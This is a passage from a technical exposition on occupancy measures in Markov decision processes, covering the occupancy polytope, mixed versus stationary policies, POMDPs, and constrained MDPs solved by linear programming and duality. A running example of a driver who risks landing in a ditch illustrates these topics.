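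Other authors use "Markov" for policies that may also depend on the time step. Piunovskiy and Zhang cite the Derman–Strauch lemma that, for any policy, some Markov policy in this wider sense gives each state-action pair the same probability at every step. The policy that matches the driver who slows down after an accident would go fast on the Road with probability 1 at steps 0 and 1, 0.5 at step 2, and 0.2 at step 3. The stationary policy matches only the discounted total of each pair's probabilities over all steps.

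Laroche and his co-authors use the theorem for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed record of past runs. Such records often combine the decisions of several agents, such as doctors who treated the same patient, but most guarantees for the algorithms assume that one stationary policy produced the data. The theorem gives a stationary policy with the same expected return. Estimating this policy correctly requires weighting each recorded step by γ^t. In hundred-step runs of the driver who slows down after an accident, fast driving makes up about 0.02 of the unweighted time on the Road, compared with 0.21 under the discounted measure. Laroche and colleagues exclude agents that carry memories from one run to the next, whose occupancy has no fixed value. They can still treat such an agent's record as if it came from a policy that picks one of the agent's successive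 versions at random before each run.

### Continuous states and infinite counts

If the state is continuous, such as a position, the agent may have probability zero of being in any exact state, and the ratio d(s,a)/d(s) is then 0/0 everywhere. Laroche and colleagues replace the ratio with a Radon–Nikodym derivative, the general form of a density. For each set of actions, this derivative is a function of the state that gives the probability of choosing an action in the set. Its integral over any region of states, weighted by the state occupancy, equals the joint occupancy of that region and those actions. Their proof then repeatedly substitutes the flow equation into itself, which rebuilds the new policy's visits step by step and leaves a remainder that discounting shrinks to zero.

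The construction requires the occupancy measure to be σ-finite, meaning that countably many sets of finite occupancy cover the whole space. This always holds when γ is below 1, because the total occupancy is finite. Without discounting, it can fail even in the driver's process. The driver who slows down after the first accident makes, on average, two fast steps and two climbing steps, and then drives slowly forever, so the undiscounted counts are (∞, 2, 2). No stationary policy has these counts, because a stationary driver goes fast infinitely often if the probability of going fast is positive, and never if it is zero. Laroche and colleagues prove in general that the equivalence may fail without σ-finiteness. They also show that the problem cannot arise if every deterministic stationary policy has a finite occupancy measure, because every other policy then has one too.

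In the published version, Laroche and Tachet Des Combes write that textbooks have reported the equivalence for countable spaces for decades, but that its extension to continuous states had remained unproved until their paper. That claim seems too strong for discounted processes. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) already states the equivalence for a very general class of continuous spaces. It credits the proof to Borkar's 1988 paper, whose argument for countable spaces carries over because it does not use continuity of the transition probabilities. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes go further in their treatment of undiscounted and infinite occupancies.

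### The occupancy polytope

The non-negative solutions of the flow equations are exactly the occupancy measures that policies can produce, so we can study all policies at once by studying the set of these solutions. The set is convex because any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. It is bounded because the entries of each solution are non-negative and sum to 1. Since finitely many linear equations and inequalities define this bounded set, it is a polytope, which generalizes a polygon to any number of dimensions. It is called the occupancy polytope.

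With |S| states and |A| actions in each, there are |S||A| unknowns and |S| equations. The equations are independent when γ is below 1, because keeping only one action per state leaves an invertible matrix. The solutions form an affine space of dimension |S|(|A|−1), as Karwowski and colleagues state. The polytope has this full dimension if the agent can reach every state. A policy that gives every action a positive probability then has an occupancy measure with no zeros, so a small enough move in any direction the equations allow stays inside the polytope. The driver has three state-action pairs and two states, so the polytope is a line segment. Its ends are (1, 0, 0) for always slow and (0, 0.55, 0.45) for always fast.

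The corners of the polytope are the measures of deterministic policies. To see that each such measure is a corner, suppose it were an average of two other measures. Both would have to be zero wherever the average is zero, so their policies would visit no new states and use no new actions. Both policies would then choose the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, which would make all three measures equal. For the other direction, *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the fact that each corner of a polytope is the unique maximiser of some reward function. Every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so each corner must be the measure of a deterministic policy.

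Different deterministic policies can share a corner. With the tow truck available, the driver has four deterministic policies, but the two that always go slow have the same measure. The polytope is a triangle with these corners:

| Policy on the Road | Policy in the Ditch | d for (slow, fast, climb, tow) |
|---|---|---|
| slow | either | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| fast | climb | (0, 0.55, 0.45, 0) |
| fast | tow | (0, 0.69, 0, 0.31) |

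If the driver sometimes started in the Ditch, the first corner would split in two and the triangle would become a quadrilateral. Müller and Montúfar show that when every policy visits every state, the polytope's corners, edges and faces fit together in the same way as those of the set of stationary policies. Neighbouring corners then belong to deterministic policies that differ in a single state.

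For long-run averages, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* shows that at least |S|(|A|−1) entries are zero at each corner, which leaves at most |S| nonzero entries, just enough for one action per state. In continuous spaces the set of occupancy measures is no longer a polytope, but Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that if the measures are finite, the set's extreme points, which generalise corners, still come from deterministic stationary policies.

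### Mixing runs and mixing actions

Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so a randomised policy has the same occupancy measure as a random choice among deterministic policies, made once before the run begins. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) call this splitting a policy, and *On occupation measures for total-reward MDPs* presents their results on it for finite discounted MDPs. They also consider splits into policies that may randomise only outside a chosen set of states. Syed and colleagues use the term "mixed policy" for choosing a stationary policy at random at the start and following it throughout.

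Suppose the driver chooses "always fast" for the whole run with probability 0.4 and "always slow" otherwise. The occupancy measure is the average of the two measures with these weights:

0.6 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 0.55, 0.45) = (0.60, 0.22, 0.18)

The stationary policy with this measure goes fast with probability 11/41, as calculated above, not 0.4. A driver who goes fast with probability 0.4 at each step on the Road spends more time in the Ditch.

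| Rule | slow | fast | climb | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast for the whole run with probability 0.4, otherwise always slow | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| Fast with probability 11/41 at each step | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| Fast with probability 0.4 at each step | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

The difference arises because fast drivers are on the Road only 55% of the time, while slow drivers are always there. If 40 of 100 drivers are always fast and the other 60 are always slow, then at a random moment drawn with discounted weights we expect to find 82 drivers on the Road, of whom 22 are fast. The recovered policy reproduces this proportion, so it weights each original policy by how often that policy visits the state.

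Mixing the actions of two policies can also produce a policy that performs worse than either. For example, a walker at a crossroads can get home by going left twice or right twice, but reversing direction after the first step leads back to the crossroads. "Always left" and "always right" both take two steps. Choosing left or right with equal probability at every step takes four steps on average, because half the time the second step returns the walker to the crossroads. Mixing the two occupancy measures avoids this. The recovered policy chooses at random only at the crossroads and then continues in the same direction, because only "always left" ever reaches the left-hand path, and likewise for the right.

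Syed and colleagues used the conversion in apprenticeship learning, where a program tries to perform at least as well as a demonstrator without knowing the true rewards. Earlier algorithms returned mixed policies. Averaging the occupancy measures of a mixed policy's components and dividing gives one stationary policy with the same value, which is easier to describe and interpret. But their converted version of an earlier algorithm was slow, taking about 3,650 seconds on a grid of 64 by 64 states, compared with 114 for a version that returned a mixture. They suspect that the delay came from calling a linear-programming solver in every round.

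### Return as a function of the policy

Because the return is a weighted sum of the entries of d, averaging two occupancy measures also averages their returns. As a function of the action probabilities, however, the return is not linear, because changing what the agent does in a state also changes how often it gets there. For the driver who goes fast with probability p, solving the flow equations gives

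J = 1 + 2p / (11 + 9p)

The return rises from 1 at p = 0 to 1.1 at p = 1, but p = 0.5 already gives a return of about 1.065, which is nearly two-thirds of the gain. Further increases in p add less because the agent spends less time on the Road as p rises.

Müller and Montúfar give an exact formula for this distortion. Changing the policy in a single state s moves d along a straight line, but not at a constant rate. When the policy has moved a fraction p of the way from one set of action probabilities in s to another, the measure has moved a fraction p × d_p(s)/d_1(s) of the way along its line, where d_p(s) is the current occupancy of s and d_1(s) is its occupancy when the change is complete. For the driver with p = 0.4, the fraction is 0.4 × 0.753/0.55, about 0.55. With p = 11/41 it is exactly 0.4, which accounts for the second row of the table.

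When the policy changes in several states at once, the path can curve. Both the occupancies and the return are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, because the formula for d contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on the policy. The degree of these polynomials is at most the number of states in which the policy varies. The return need not be convex or concave in the action probabilities. In the walker's example, the policy halfway between two good policies is bad. In the polytope, the same problem has a linear objective, so a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall, and linear programming can find it.

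### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, and several states may produce the same one. A memoryless policy, which chooses actions based only on the current observation, must use the same action probabilities in all of those states. The occupancy measures of such policies make up only part of the polytope, and that part may not be convex.

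Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, give an example with two states and two actions, using long-run averages. In state 1, action 1 keeps the agent there and action 2 moves it to state 2. In state 2, both actions lead to either state with equal probability. The agent's sensor gives no information, so a memoryless policy is a single number, the probability of action 1, and the attainable measures form a curve. If the agent could see the state, they would form a triangle.

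| Probability of action 1 | State 1, action 1 | State 1, action 2 | State 2, action 1 | State 2, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The midpoint of the first and last rows is (1/2, 1/6, 0, 1/3). To produce it, the agent would have to choose action 1 three-quarters of the time in state 1 and never in state 2. An agent that cannot tell the states apart cannot do this, so this average of two attainable measures is not attainable.

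Müller and Montúfar translate the restriction into equations. Equal action probabilities in states 1 and 2 mean that d(1,a)/d(1) = d(2,a)/d(2), and clearing the fractions gives

d(1,a) d(2) = d(2,a) d(1)

The condition is now polynomial rather than linear, because the unknowns multiply each other. Its degree depends on how many states the observations do not distinguish. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) uses this description to search for policies by optimizing a still-linear objective under polynomial constraints.

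Without convexity, a search can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but worse than some distant one. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The best memoryless policy may also have to randomise. In another example by Montúfar and colleagues, a blind agent earns 1 if its action matches the hidden state and loses 1 otherwise, and the state changes randomly, but only after a match. With three states, an agent that always takes the same action eventually gets stuck in a state that the action does not match, and earns −1 per step from then on. An agent that chooses uniformly at random earns −1/3 per step on average.

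Memory makes the set of achievable occupancy measures convex again, because the agent can toss a coin before the run, remember the result, and follow one of two policies throughout. Memory also lets the agent infer the hidden state from earlier observations. One can then treat the agent's probabilities for the hidden states as the state of a new, fully observed MDP, though this MDP has a continuum of states instead of a finite list.

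## Constrained problems as linear programs

In a constrained MDP, each state-action pair has a cost c(s,a) as well as a reward. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected discounted average cost is at most a budget b. The average cost is Σ d(s,a)c(s,a), for the same reason that the return is Σ d(s,a)r(s,a). Since the non-negative solutions of the flow equations are exactly the occupancy measures, the whole problem is a linear program whose unknowns are the entries of d:

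maximise Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ_a d(s′,a) = (1−γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a) for every state s′,

Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ b,

d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

With K different costs there are K budget inequalities. Each one restricts the occupancy polytope to one side of a hyperplane, so the feasible set is still a polytope. Dividing each entry of the optimal occupancy measure by the total occupancy of its state gives a stationary policy.

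### Writing limits as costs

Many requirements that do not look like costs fit this form.

| Requirement | Cost c(s,a) | Budget b |
|---|---|---|
| At most 18% of the time in the Ditch | 1 for every action in the Ditch, 0 elsewhere | 0.18 |
| Never go fast on the Road | 1 for (Road,fast), 0 elsewhere | 0 |
| An average of at least m on a second reward r₂ | −r₂(s,a) | −m |
| Go fast on at most 10% of visits to the Road | 0.9 for (Road,fast), −0.1 for (Road,slow), 0 in the Ditch | 0 |

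Deleting the action from the model has the same effect as the ban in the second row and is usually simpler. For the minimum return in the third row, Jiang and Ye use a cost of 1 − r₂ and a budget of 1 − m, in normalised units, which keeps every cost between 0 and 1 if the second reward r₂ lies in that range. The entries of d sum to 1, so adding 1 to every cost raises the average by exactly 1.

The last row starts out as a ratio, d(Road,fast)/d(Road) ≤ 0.1, which is not linear. Multiplying by d(Road) and moving everything to one side gives

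0.9 d(Road,fast) − 0.1 d(Road,slow) ≤ 0

which is. A driver who never visits the Road satisfies it trivially, as 0 ≤ 0. For a stationary driver the limit means going fast with probability at most 0.1, and the best return is then about 1.017. A driver with a memory could satisfy the same limit by going fast for certain at the second step and slowly at all others, because the limit restricts only the discounted share, which is then about 9.7%.

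Some requirements on a whole run also become linear if the state records enough of the past. To limit the chance of any accident in a four-step run, one can add to the state a flag that switches on at the first visit to the Ditch. The chance of an accident is then the total occupancy of the flagged states at the last step. Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, do this for any task that a formula of temporal logic can describe, such as "reach the goal and avoid the obstacle until then". They translate the formula into a finite automaton, which tracks progress on the task, and add the automaton's state to the agent's. A reward of 1 for ending in an accepting state makes the probability of success an expected return, which they require to be at least 1 − δ. The resulting program can be large. With two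 agents, the number of unknowns at each step is the number of automaton states multiplied by the numbers of states and actions of both agents, so Kalagarla and colleagues split the problem into two smaller programs.

All costs must use the same discount factor as the reward. The stationary policy equivalent to a given history-dependent one changes with γ, so two discount factors require two occupancy measures. The pairs of measures that a single stationary policy can produce need not form a convex set. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, cites a 2000 theorem by Feinberg that checking whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard when there are m states and 2m − 1 constraints with distinct discount factors.

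### The driver with a budget

Suppose the driver may spend at most 18% of the discounted time in the Ditch. Always going fast takes 45%, so the budget rules it out. The Ditch equation, 0.55 d(Ditch,climb) = 0.45 d(Road,fast), means that every unit of time in the Ditch supports 11/9 units of fast driving. Writing x for the time in the Ditch, we have

d = (1 − 20x/9, 11x/9, x)

and the return is (1 − 20x/9) + 2 × 11x/9 = 1 + 2x/9. This rises with x, so the driver should use the whole budget. With x = 0.18 the optimal table is (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) and the return is 1.04.

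This is the earlier mixture of "always slow" and "always fast" with weights 0.6 and 0.4, whose stationary equivalent goes fast on the Road with probability 11/41. No deterministic stationary policy does as well, because "always slow" earns 1 and "always fast" exceeds the limit. If the limit were 0.44, randomising would earn about 1.098, while the best deterministic stationary policy would still earn 1. Restricting the choice to deterministic policies can therefore forfeit nearly all of the possible gain.

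The optimum uses the full budget of 0.18, which follows from a general result. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every unconstrained optimum exceeds the budget, then every constrained optimum uses all of it. Suppose a constrained optimum left some budget unused. Mixing its occupancy measure with a small enough amount of an unconstrained optimum's would raise the return while keeping the cost within the limit, which contradicts optimality. Someone who sets a budget as a generous upper limit should therefore expect the agent to reach it.

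### The dual program

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which looks for the lowest upper bound on the first program's optimum. Here we can find such bounds by choosing a number v(s) for each state and a price λ ≥ 0 such that, for every state-action pair,

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Take any d that satisfies the constraints, multiply each of these inequalities by d(s,a) and add them up. By the flow equations, the terms in v combine to (1−γ) Σ_s ρ(s)v(s), which leaves

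Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ (1−γ) Σ_s ρ(s)v(s) + λ Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1−γ) Σ_s ρ(s)v(s) + λb

The last step uses the budget. No policy within the budget can earn more than the right-hand side, and the dual program chooses v and λ to make it as small as possible:

minimise (1−γ) Σ_s ρ(s)v(s) + λb

subject to the inequality above for every pair, and λ ≥ 0.

Without the terms in λ, this is Bellman's equation written as inequalities, and the smallest v that satisfies them gives the value of each state under the best policy. With λ included, v(s) is the best value when each unit of cost reduces the reward by λ, making it r − λc. The original program has one unknown for each state-action pair and one equation for each state, while the dual has one unknown for each state and one inequality for each pair. Each budget adds a constraint to the original program and a multiplier, as an extra unknown,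 to the dual.

For the driver, the dual is to minimise 0.1 v(Road) + 0.18λ subject to

v(Road) ≥ 1 + 0.9 v(Road)

v(Road) ≥ 2 + 0.45 v(Road) + 0.45 v(Ditch)

v(Ditch) ≥ −λ + 0.45 v(Road) + 0.45 v(Ditch)

If the two programs have the same optimal value, both "≤" signs in the bound must be equalities at the optimum. Any pair with d(s,a) > 0 must then satisfy its inequality exactly, and λ can be positive only if the agent uses the whole budget. All three entries of (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) are positive, so all three inequalities become equations. Solving them in order gives v(Road) = 10, v(Ditch) = 70/9 ≈ 7.78, and λ = 2/9. The dual objective is 0.1 × 10 + 0.18 × 2/9 = 1.04. This upper bound equals the return of an actual policy, so the primal and dual solutions must both be optimal.

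The shadow price is also the rate at which a larger budget would raise the return. The best return is 1 + 2b/9 for any budget b from 0 to 0.45, so increasing the budget from 0.18 to 0.20 raises the return by about 0.0044. Above 0.45, the driver can always go fast, so a larger budget doesn't raise the return and the shadow price is zero.

### Strong duality and its conditions

The bound holds for every choice of v and λ, which is called weak duality. Strong duality means that the two optimal values are also equal. For a finite discounted MDP, strong duality requires only that at least one policy satisfy the budgets. This is because a linear program with a feasible solution and a bounded objective always has the same optimum as its dual, and the objective is bounded here because the entries of d sum to 1.

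The same equality holds if we optimise over policies instead of tables, even though the return is not concave in the action probabilities. The set of (cost, return) pairs that policies can achieve is convex because it is a linear image of the occupancy polytope. Convexity fails if we allow only deterministic stationary policies. The best such policy within the driver's budget has a return of 1, but the lowest upper bound obtainable from prices is still 1.04.

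Many papers on constrained MDPs make a stronger assumption, Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly below the budget. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this condition to bound the optimal λ. If a policy leaves an amount ξ of the budget unused, the optimal λ is at most the difference between the optimal return and that policy's return, divided by ξ. Learning algorithms that adjust λ step by step need such a bound to know how far to search. For the driver, "always slow" leaves all 0.18 unused and has a return 0.04 below the optimum, so the bound is 0.04/0.18 = 2/9, which here equals the optimal λ. With a budget of zero, no policy can stay strictly below the budget. Strong duality still holds, with both optima equal to 1, but every λ from 2/9 upwards is optimal.

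Strong duality needs further conditions when there are infinitely many states or no discounting. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman proves it under such conditions. He also gives a linear program for directly finding an optimal mixture of deterministic stationary policies.

### Why the price does not determine the policy

Solving the dual gives the optimal value here but does not identify an optimal policy. Subtracting 2/9 from the reward in the Ditch gives an unconstrained MDP in which "always slow" earns 1 and "always fast" earns 1.1 − 0.45 × 2/9, which is also 1. The return is linear along the segment between them, so every mixture earns 1 too. Adding back λb = 0.04 gives the correct optimal value of 1.04, but the mixture that meets the budget exactly has the same penalised return as the others. Most standard methods for unconstrained MDPs would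 return one of the two deterministic policies, and neither solves the constrained problem.

No other constant penalty helps. With a penalty of 0.20 the best policy is always to go fast, and with 0.25 it is always to go slow. Whenever every optimal policy of a constrained MDP must randomise, the optimal penalty produces a tie of this kind, because an unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Ding and colleagues call the mistaken reduction to a single reward the scalarisation fallacy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only uniform play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, the right policy is the tied policy for which no change in λ would lower the sum of λb and the policy's value under the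 reward r − λc. If the driver always goes fast, raising λ lowers this sum, and if the driver always goes slow, lowering λ does. At (0.60, 0.22, 0.18), changing λ has no effect.

The Lagrange multiplier is still useful because it narrows the search to the tied policies. In the driver example, only the correct mixture of those policies uses exactly the whole budget.

### How much randomisation is necessary

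A corner of the constrained polytope has at most |S| + K nonzero entries, one for each flow equation and each budget. Each visited state has at least one nonzero entry, which leaves at most K for additional actions. Unvisited states drop out of the count along with their flow equations. Some corner is always optimal, so some optimal stationary policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic one. The driver's problem has two states and one budget, and its solution has three nonzero entries.

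The alternative is to randomise once, before the run. A corner of the constrained polytope lies on a face of the original polytope with dimension at most K, and any point of such a face is a weighted average of at most K + 1 of its corners. These corners correspond to deterministic policies, so a mixture of at most K + 1 of them is enough. Denardo and colleagues attribute both results to Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), who proved them for countably many states. They add that the policies in the mixture can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. An operator with three budgets therefore needs at most four deterministic policies, which differ in at most three states.

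The two methods have the same expected costs but distribute the costs differently across runs. If the driver tosses a coin before the run, 60% of runs never enter the Ditch, and the other 40% spend an average of 45% of their time there. The constraint applies only to the average over all runs.

Randomising may be unacceptable for other reasons. The same blog post gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, which raises problems of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would solve only the reproducibility problem. A policy that depends on the time step can randomise much less. By another theorem of Feinberg and Shwartz, some optimal policy randomises at most K times in total, at particular states and steps, and is deterministic and stationary after a finite number of steps. For our driver, this policy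 goes fast on the Road at steps 0, 1 and 2, goes fast with probability of about 0.95 at step 3, and goes slow from then on. It has the same occupancy measure as the stationary optimum. The driver who goes fast until the first accident and slowly afterwards never randomises, spends about 15% of the time in the Ditch and earns about 1.03.

Finding the best deterministic stationary policy is much harder than solving the linear program. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that even deciding whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of finding a route through a network that visits each of N places once and returns to the start. Each place becomes a state, each link becomes an action, and leaving the starting place earns a reward of 1. A policy that follows a complete tour collects a discounted total of 1/(1−γ^N). If the constraints require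 the total to equal this amount, a deterministic policy must return to the start after exactly N steps, which it can only do by completing a tour. A fast method for checking feasibility would therefore also determine quickly whether a tour exists, and no known method does that for every large network.

### Budgets and fixed penalties

To set a budget, the designer has to know how much cost is acceptable, whereas setting a penalty requires knowing how much reward a unit of cost is worth. Singh and colleagues give the example of a battery-powered wireless transmitter that stores data packets in a queue. Using more power makes each transmission more likely to succeed, and the operator wants to use as little power as possible while keeping the average queue below a given length. The operator may well know how long a queue users will tolerate, but not how much battery power a shorter queue is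 worth.

A designer who has only a limit in mind can find a suitable penalty by trial and error, but that penalty will suit only one environment. For example, a penalty of 2/9 for time in the Ditch, set when the driver's chance of climbing out is 0.5, may no longer be suitable if that chance changes.

| Chance of climbing out | Ditch time with penalty 2/9 | Return, before penalty | Ditch time with budget 0.18 | Return | Price of the budget |
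|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 1.004 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | anything from 0 to 0.45 | 1 to 1.1 | 0.18 | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 1.13 | 0.72 |

When climbing gets easier, accidents set the driver back less, and a driver with a fixed penalty goes fast all the time. The share of time in the Ditch rises to 37%, twice what the designer intended. With a budget, it stays at 18%, and the driver goes fast more often within that limit. The budget also does not depend on the scale of the rewards. If the reward for fast driving were 3 instead of 2, the penalty of 2/9 would be too small to restrain the driver, but the optimal table under the budget would not change.

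The first row shows the disadvantage of a budget. When climbing gets harder, the driver still spends 18% of the time in the Ditch, to gain 0.004 in return, because the program puts no weight on the cost below the limit. If time in the Ditch means a repair bill in the same currency as the reward, the penalty is the better choice, since the number of accidents should then depend on how profitable they are. A budget is more suitable when the designer knows or must obey a specific limit, such as a legal maximum or the capacity of a battery. One can also use both, by subtracting a known penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and capping the total cost.

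### Specifying the costs

Ray, Achiam and Amodei propose constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) report that maximising reward under safety constraints is now common, but that researchers express the constraints in many ways and have rarely studied how these relate to one another.

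A common objection to constraints is that a designer who cannot write a reward function that covers everything important may not be able to write a cost function that does so either. *Learning to be Safe*, a paper on deep reinforcement learning, makes a version of this objection. It argues that people cannot specify safety by hand for messy, open-world environments, and that agents may have to learn safety specifications in one set of tasks and apply them in others.

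The usual reply is that several separate requirements are easier to write down than a single reward that weighs them against each other. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* takes this view, with the examples of limiting the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, and of a self-driving car that has to be safe, efficient and comfortable. Designers can also use the dual variables to check their choices. The driver's designer can see that the limit of 0.18 reduces the return by 2/9 for each unit of Ditch time it prevents, and can reconsider the limit if this seems too much or too little.

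The reply is convincing about weights, because separating costs from rewards spares the designer from having to compare the listed harms. But it does not help with harms that nobody listed. Suppose the driver could also take a shortcut through a farmer's field, and nobody had thought to assign a cost to it. The optimal policy would use the field whenever that raised the return, however strict the budget for the Ditch. A tighter budget might even increase use of the field, by making it more attractive than fast driving.

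### Starting points and infeasible budgets

Without constraints, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. The driver in the original example should always go fast, whether the run begins on the Road or in the Ditch. With a budget, the best policy depends on the starting distribution ρ, because a driver who sometimes starts in the Ditch must use part of the budget to get out.

| Chance of starting in the Ditch | Best probability of going fast on the Road | Return |
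|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 1 | no policy meets the budget | – |

The price is 2/9 in each of the first three rows, although the policies differ. In the last row, even a driver who always goes slow spends 2/11 of the time (about 18.2%) in the Ditch, just above the limit.

This dependence also affects agents that replan. Suppose a driver starts, with equal probability, in one of two towns and can never move to the other. The chance of climbing out of a ditch is 0.75 in one town and 0.5 in the other, and the budget for the Ditch is 0.1, averaged over the two towns. Ditch time yields more reward in the first town, so the best plan uses 0.2 there and none in the second. But a driver who solved the same problem again after starting in the first town would use only 0.1. Bellman's principle of optimality, that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal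 from any state the agent reaches, therefore fails. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the principle can also fail for long-run frequencies, even when the optimal policy is unique, and that constraints on each individual run avoid the problem.

A single budget b is feasible if the minimum cost, found by solving an unconstrained MDP, is at most b. Several budgets may each be feasible alone and still conflict. The driver can keep Ditch time below 0.1 or earn at least 1.05, but not both, because a Ditch time of 0.1 allows a return of only about 1.02. The linear program detects such conflicts. When no policy satisfies the constraints, the dual has no minimum, and the bound decreases without limit as λ grows. For the driver who starts in the Ditch, each further unit of λ eventually lowers the bound by about 0.0018, the amount by which the lowest achievable cost exceeds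 the budget.

A program can still return a usable policy in such cases if it allows an overrun z ≥ 0 with a large penalty M per unit. The budget constraint becomes Σ d(s,a)c(s,a) ≤ b + z, Mz is subtracted from the objective, and the constraint's multiplier in the dual can no longer exceed M. If the original multiplier was below M, the optimum does not change. Otherwise the agent exceeds the budget as far as is worthwhile given the penalty. For the driver who starts in the Ditch, the optimal policy for any M above 2/9 is to go slow always, with an overrun of 0.0018.

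When a budget is close to the limit of feasibility, a small change in the model can change whether it is feasible. With γ = 0.91 instead of 0.9, a slow driver who starts in the Ditch would spend only 16.5% of the discounted time there, so the budget of 0.18 would become feasible. *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems* (Altman and Gaitsgory, 1993) gives conditions under which the optimal value and policy are stable when the costs, the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

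## Learning under constraints when the transitions are unknown

The flow equations contain the transition probabilities, so an agent that does not know them cannot write down the linear program for its constrained problem. It has to learn by acting and observing what happens. It can use these observations to estimate the occupancy measures of the policies it has tried, to estimate the transition probabilities and solve the program with those estimates, or to adjust its policy gradually without doing either. In each case, the budget applies while the agent is still learning, so it may exceed the budget many times before it knows how to stay within it.

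### Estimating an occupancy measure

The simplest method is to follow the policy for n runs of T steps and count the visits to each pair, with the usual discounted weights:

d̂(s,a) = (1−γ)/n × Σ_i Σ_{t<T} γ^t 1[run i is at (s,a) at step t]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Cutting the runs off after T steps omits a share γ^T of the weight. Stopping each run with probability 1−γ after every step and recording only the last pair avoids this, but it discards most of the data. The driver who always goes fast spends 45% of the discounted time in the Ditch. With 100 long runs, the weighted counts estimate this share with a standard error of about 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the last pairs of 100 stopped runs.

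The agent can check one budget without the table, because the average discounted cost of the runs estimates Σ d(s,a)c(s,a) directly. The table becomes necessary when the quantity of interest is not linear in d, or when someone wants to compare how often two policies visit each state-action pair.

Counting works only if the agent returns to the same states. If the state is a camera image, almost every state occurs once, and a table of counts just lists the data. One can instead fit a probability density q(s) to the visited states, weighting the state at step t by γ^t, and multiply it by the policy to get d̂(s,a) = q(s)π(a|s). Because π is known, the agent has to learn only q. This works well when the state consists of a few continuous variables, such as the position and speed of a car. In high dimensions, density models need a lot of data, and their relative errors are largest in rarely visited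 regions. Images also tend to lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and a distribution confined to such a surface has no ordinary density.

The flow equation offers a way to learn from single transitions instead of whole runs. Starting from any guess d_0 for the state occupancy, one repeatedly computes

d_{k+1}(s′) = (1−γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a)π(a|s)d_k(s)

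Each round multiplies the total absolute error by at most γ. An agent that does not know P can replace the sum with observed transitions, weighted by its current estimate of how often the policy visits their first state. Because the estimate appears in its own target, its errors carry over into later estimates. If a fitted table violates the flow equations by a total of ε, it may differ from the true occupancy by as much as ε/(1−γ), which is 10ε for γ = 0.9 and 100ε for γ = 0.99. With a neural network, the fitting step can also add more error than the factor γ removes, and the recursion may then diverge.

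### Reading a ratio from a classifier

Comparing two policies often requires only the ratio of their occupancies, d_1(s,a)/d_2(s,a), which is easier to learn than either one. Suppose we draw equally many pairs from d_1 and d_2 and train a classifier g(s,a) to give the probability that a pair came from d_1. The standard training loss at a pair is, on average and up to a constant factor,

−d_1 log g − d_2 log(1−g)

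Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives d_1/g = d_2/(1−g), and therefore

g = d_1/(d_1 + d_2), log[g/(1−g)] = log(d_1/d_2)

Most classifiers compute the left side of the last equation just before converting it into a probability, so one can read off the log-ratio without fitting any density. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to estimate this log-ratio when they compare a policy with a trusted one.

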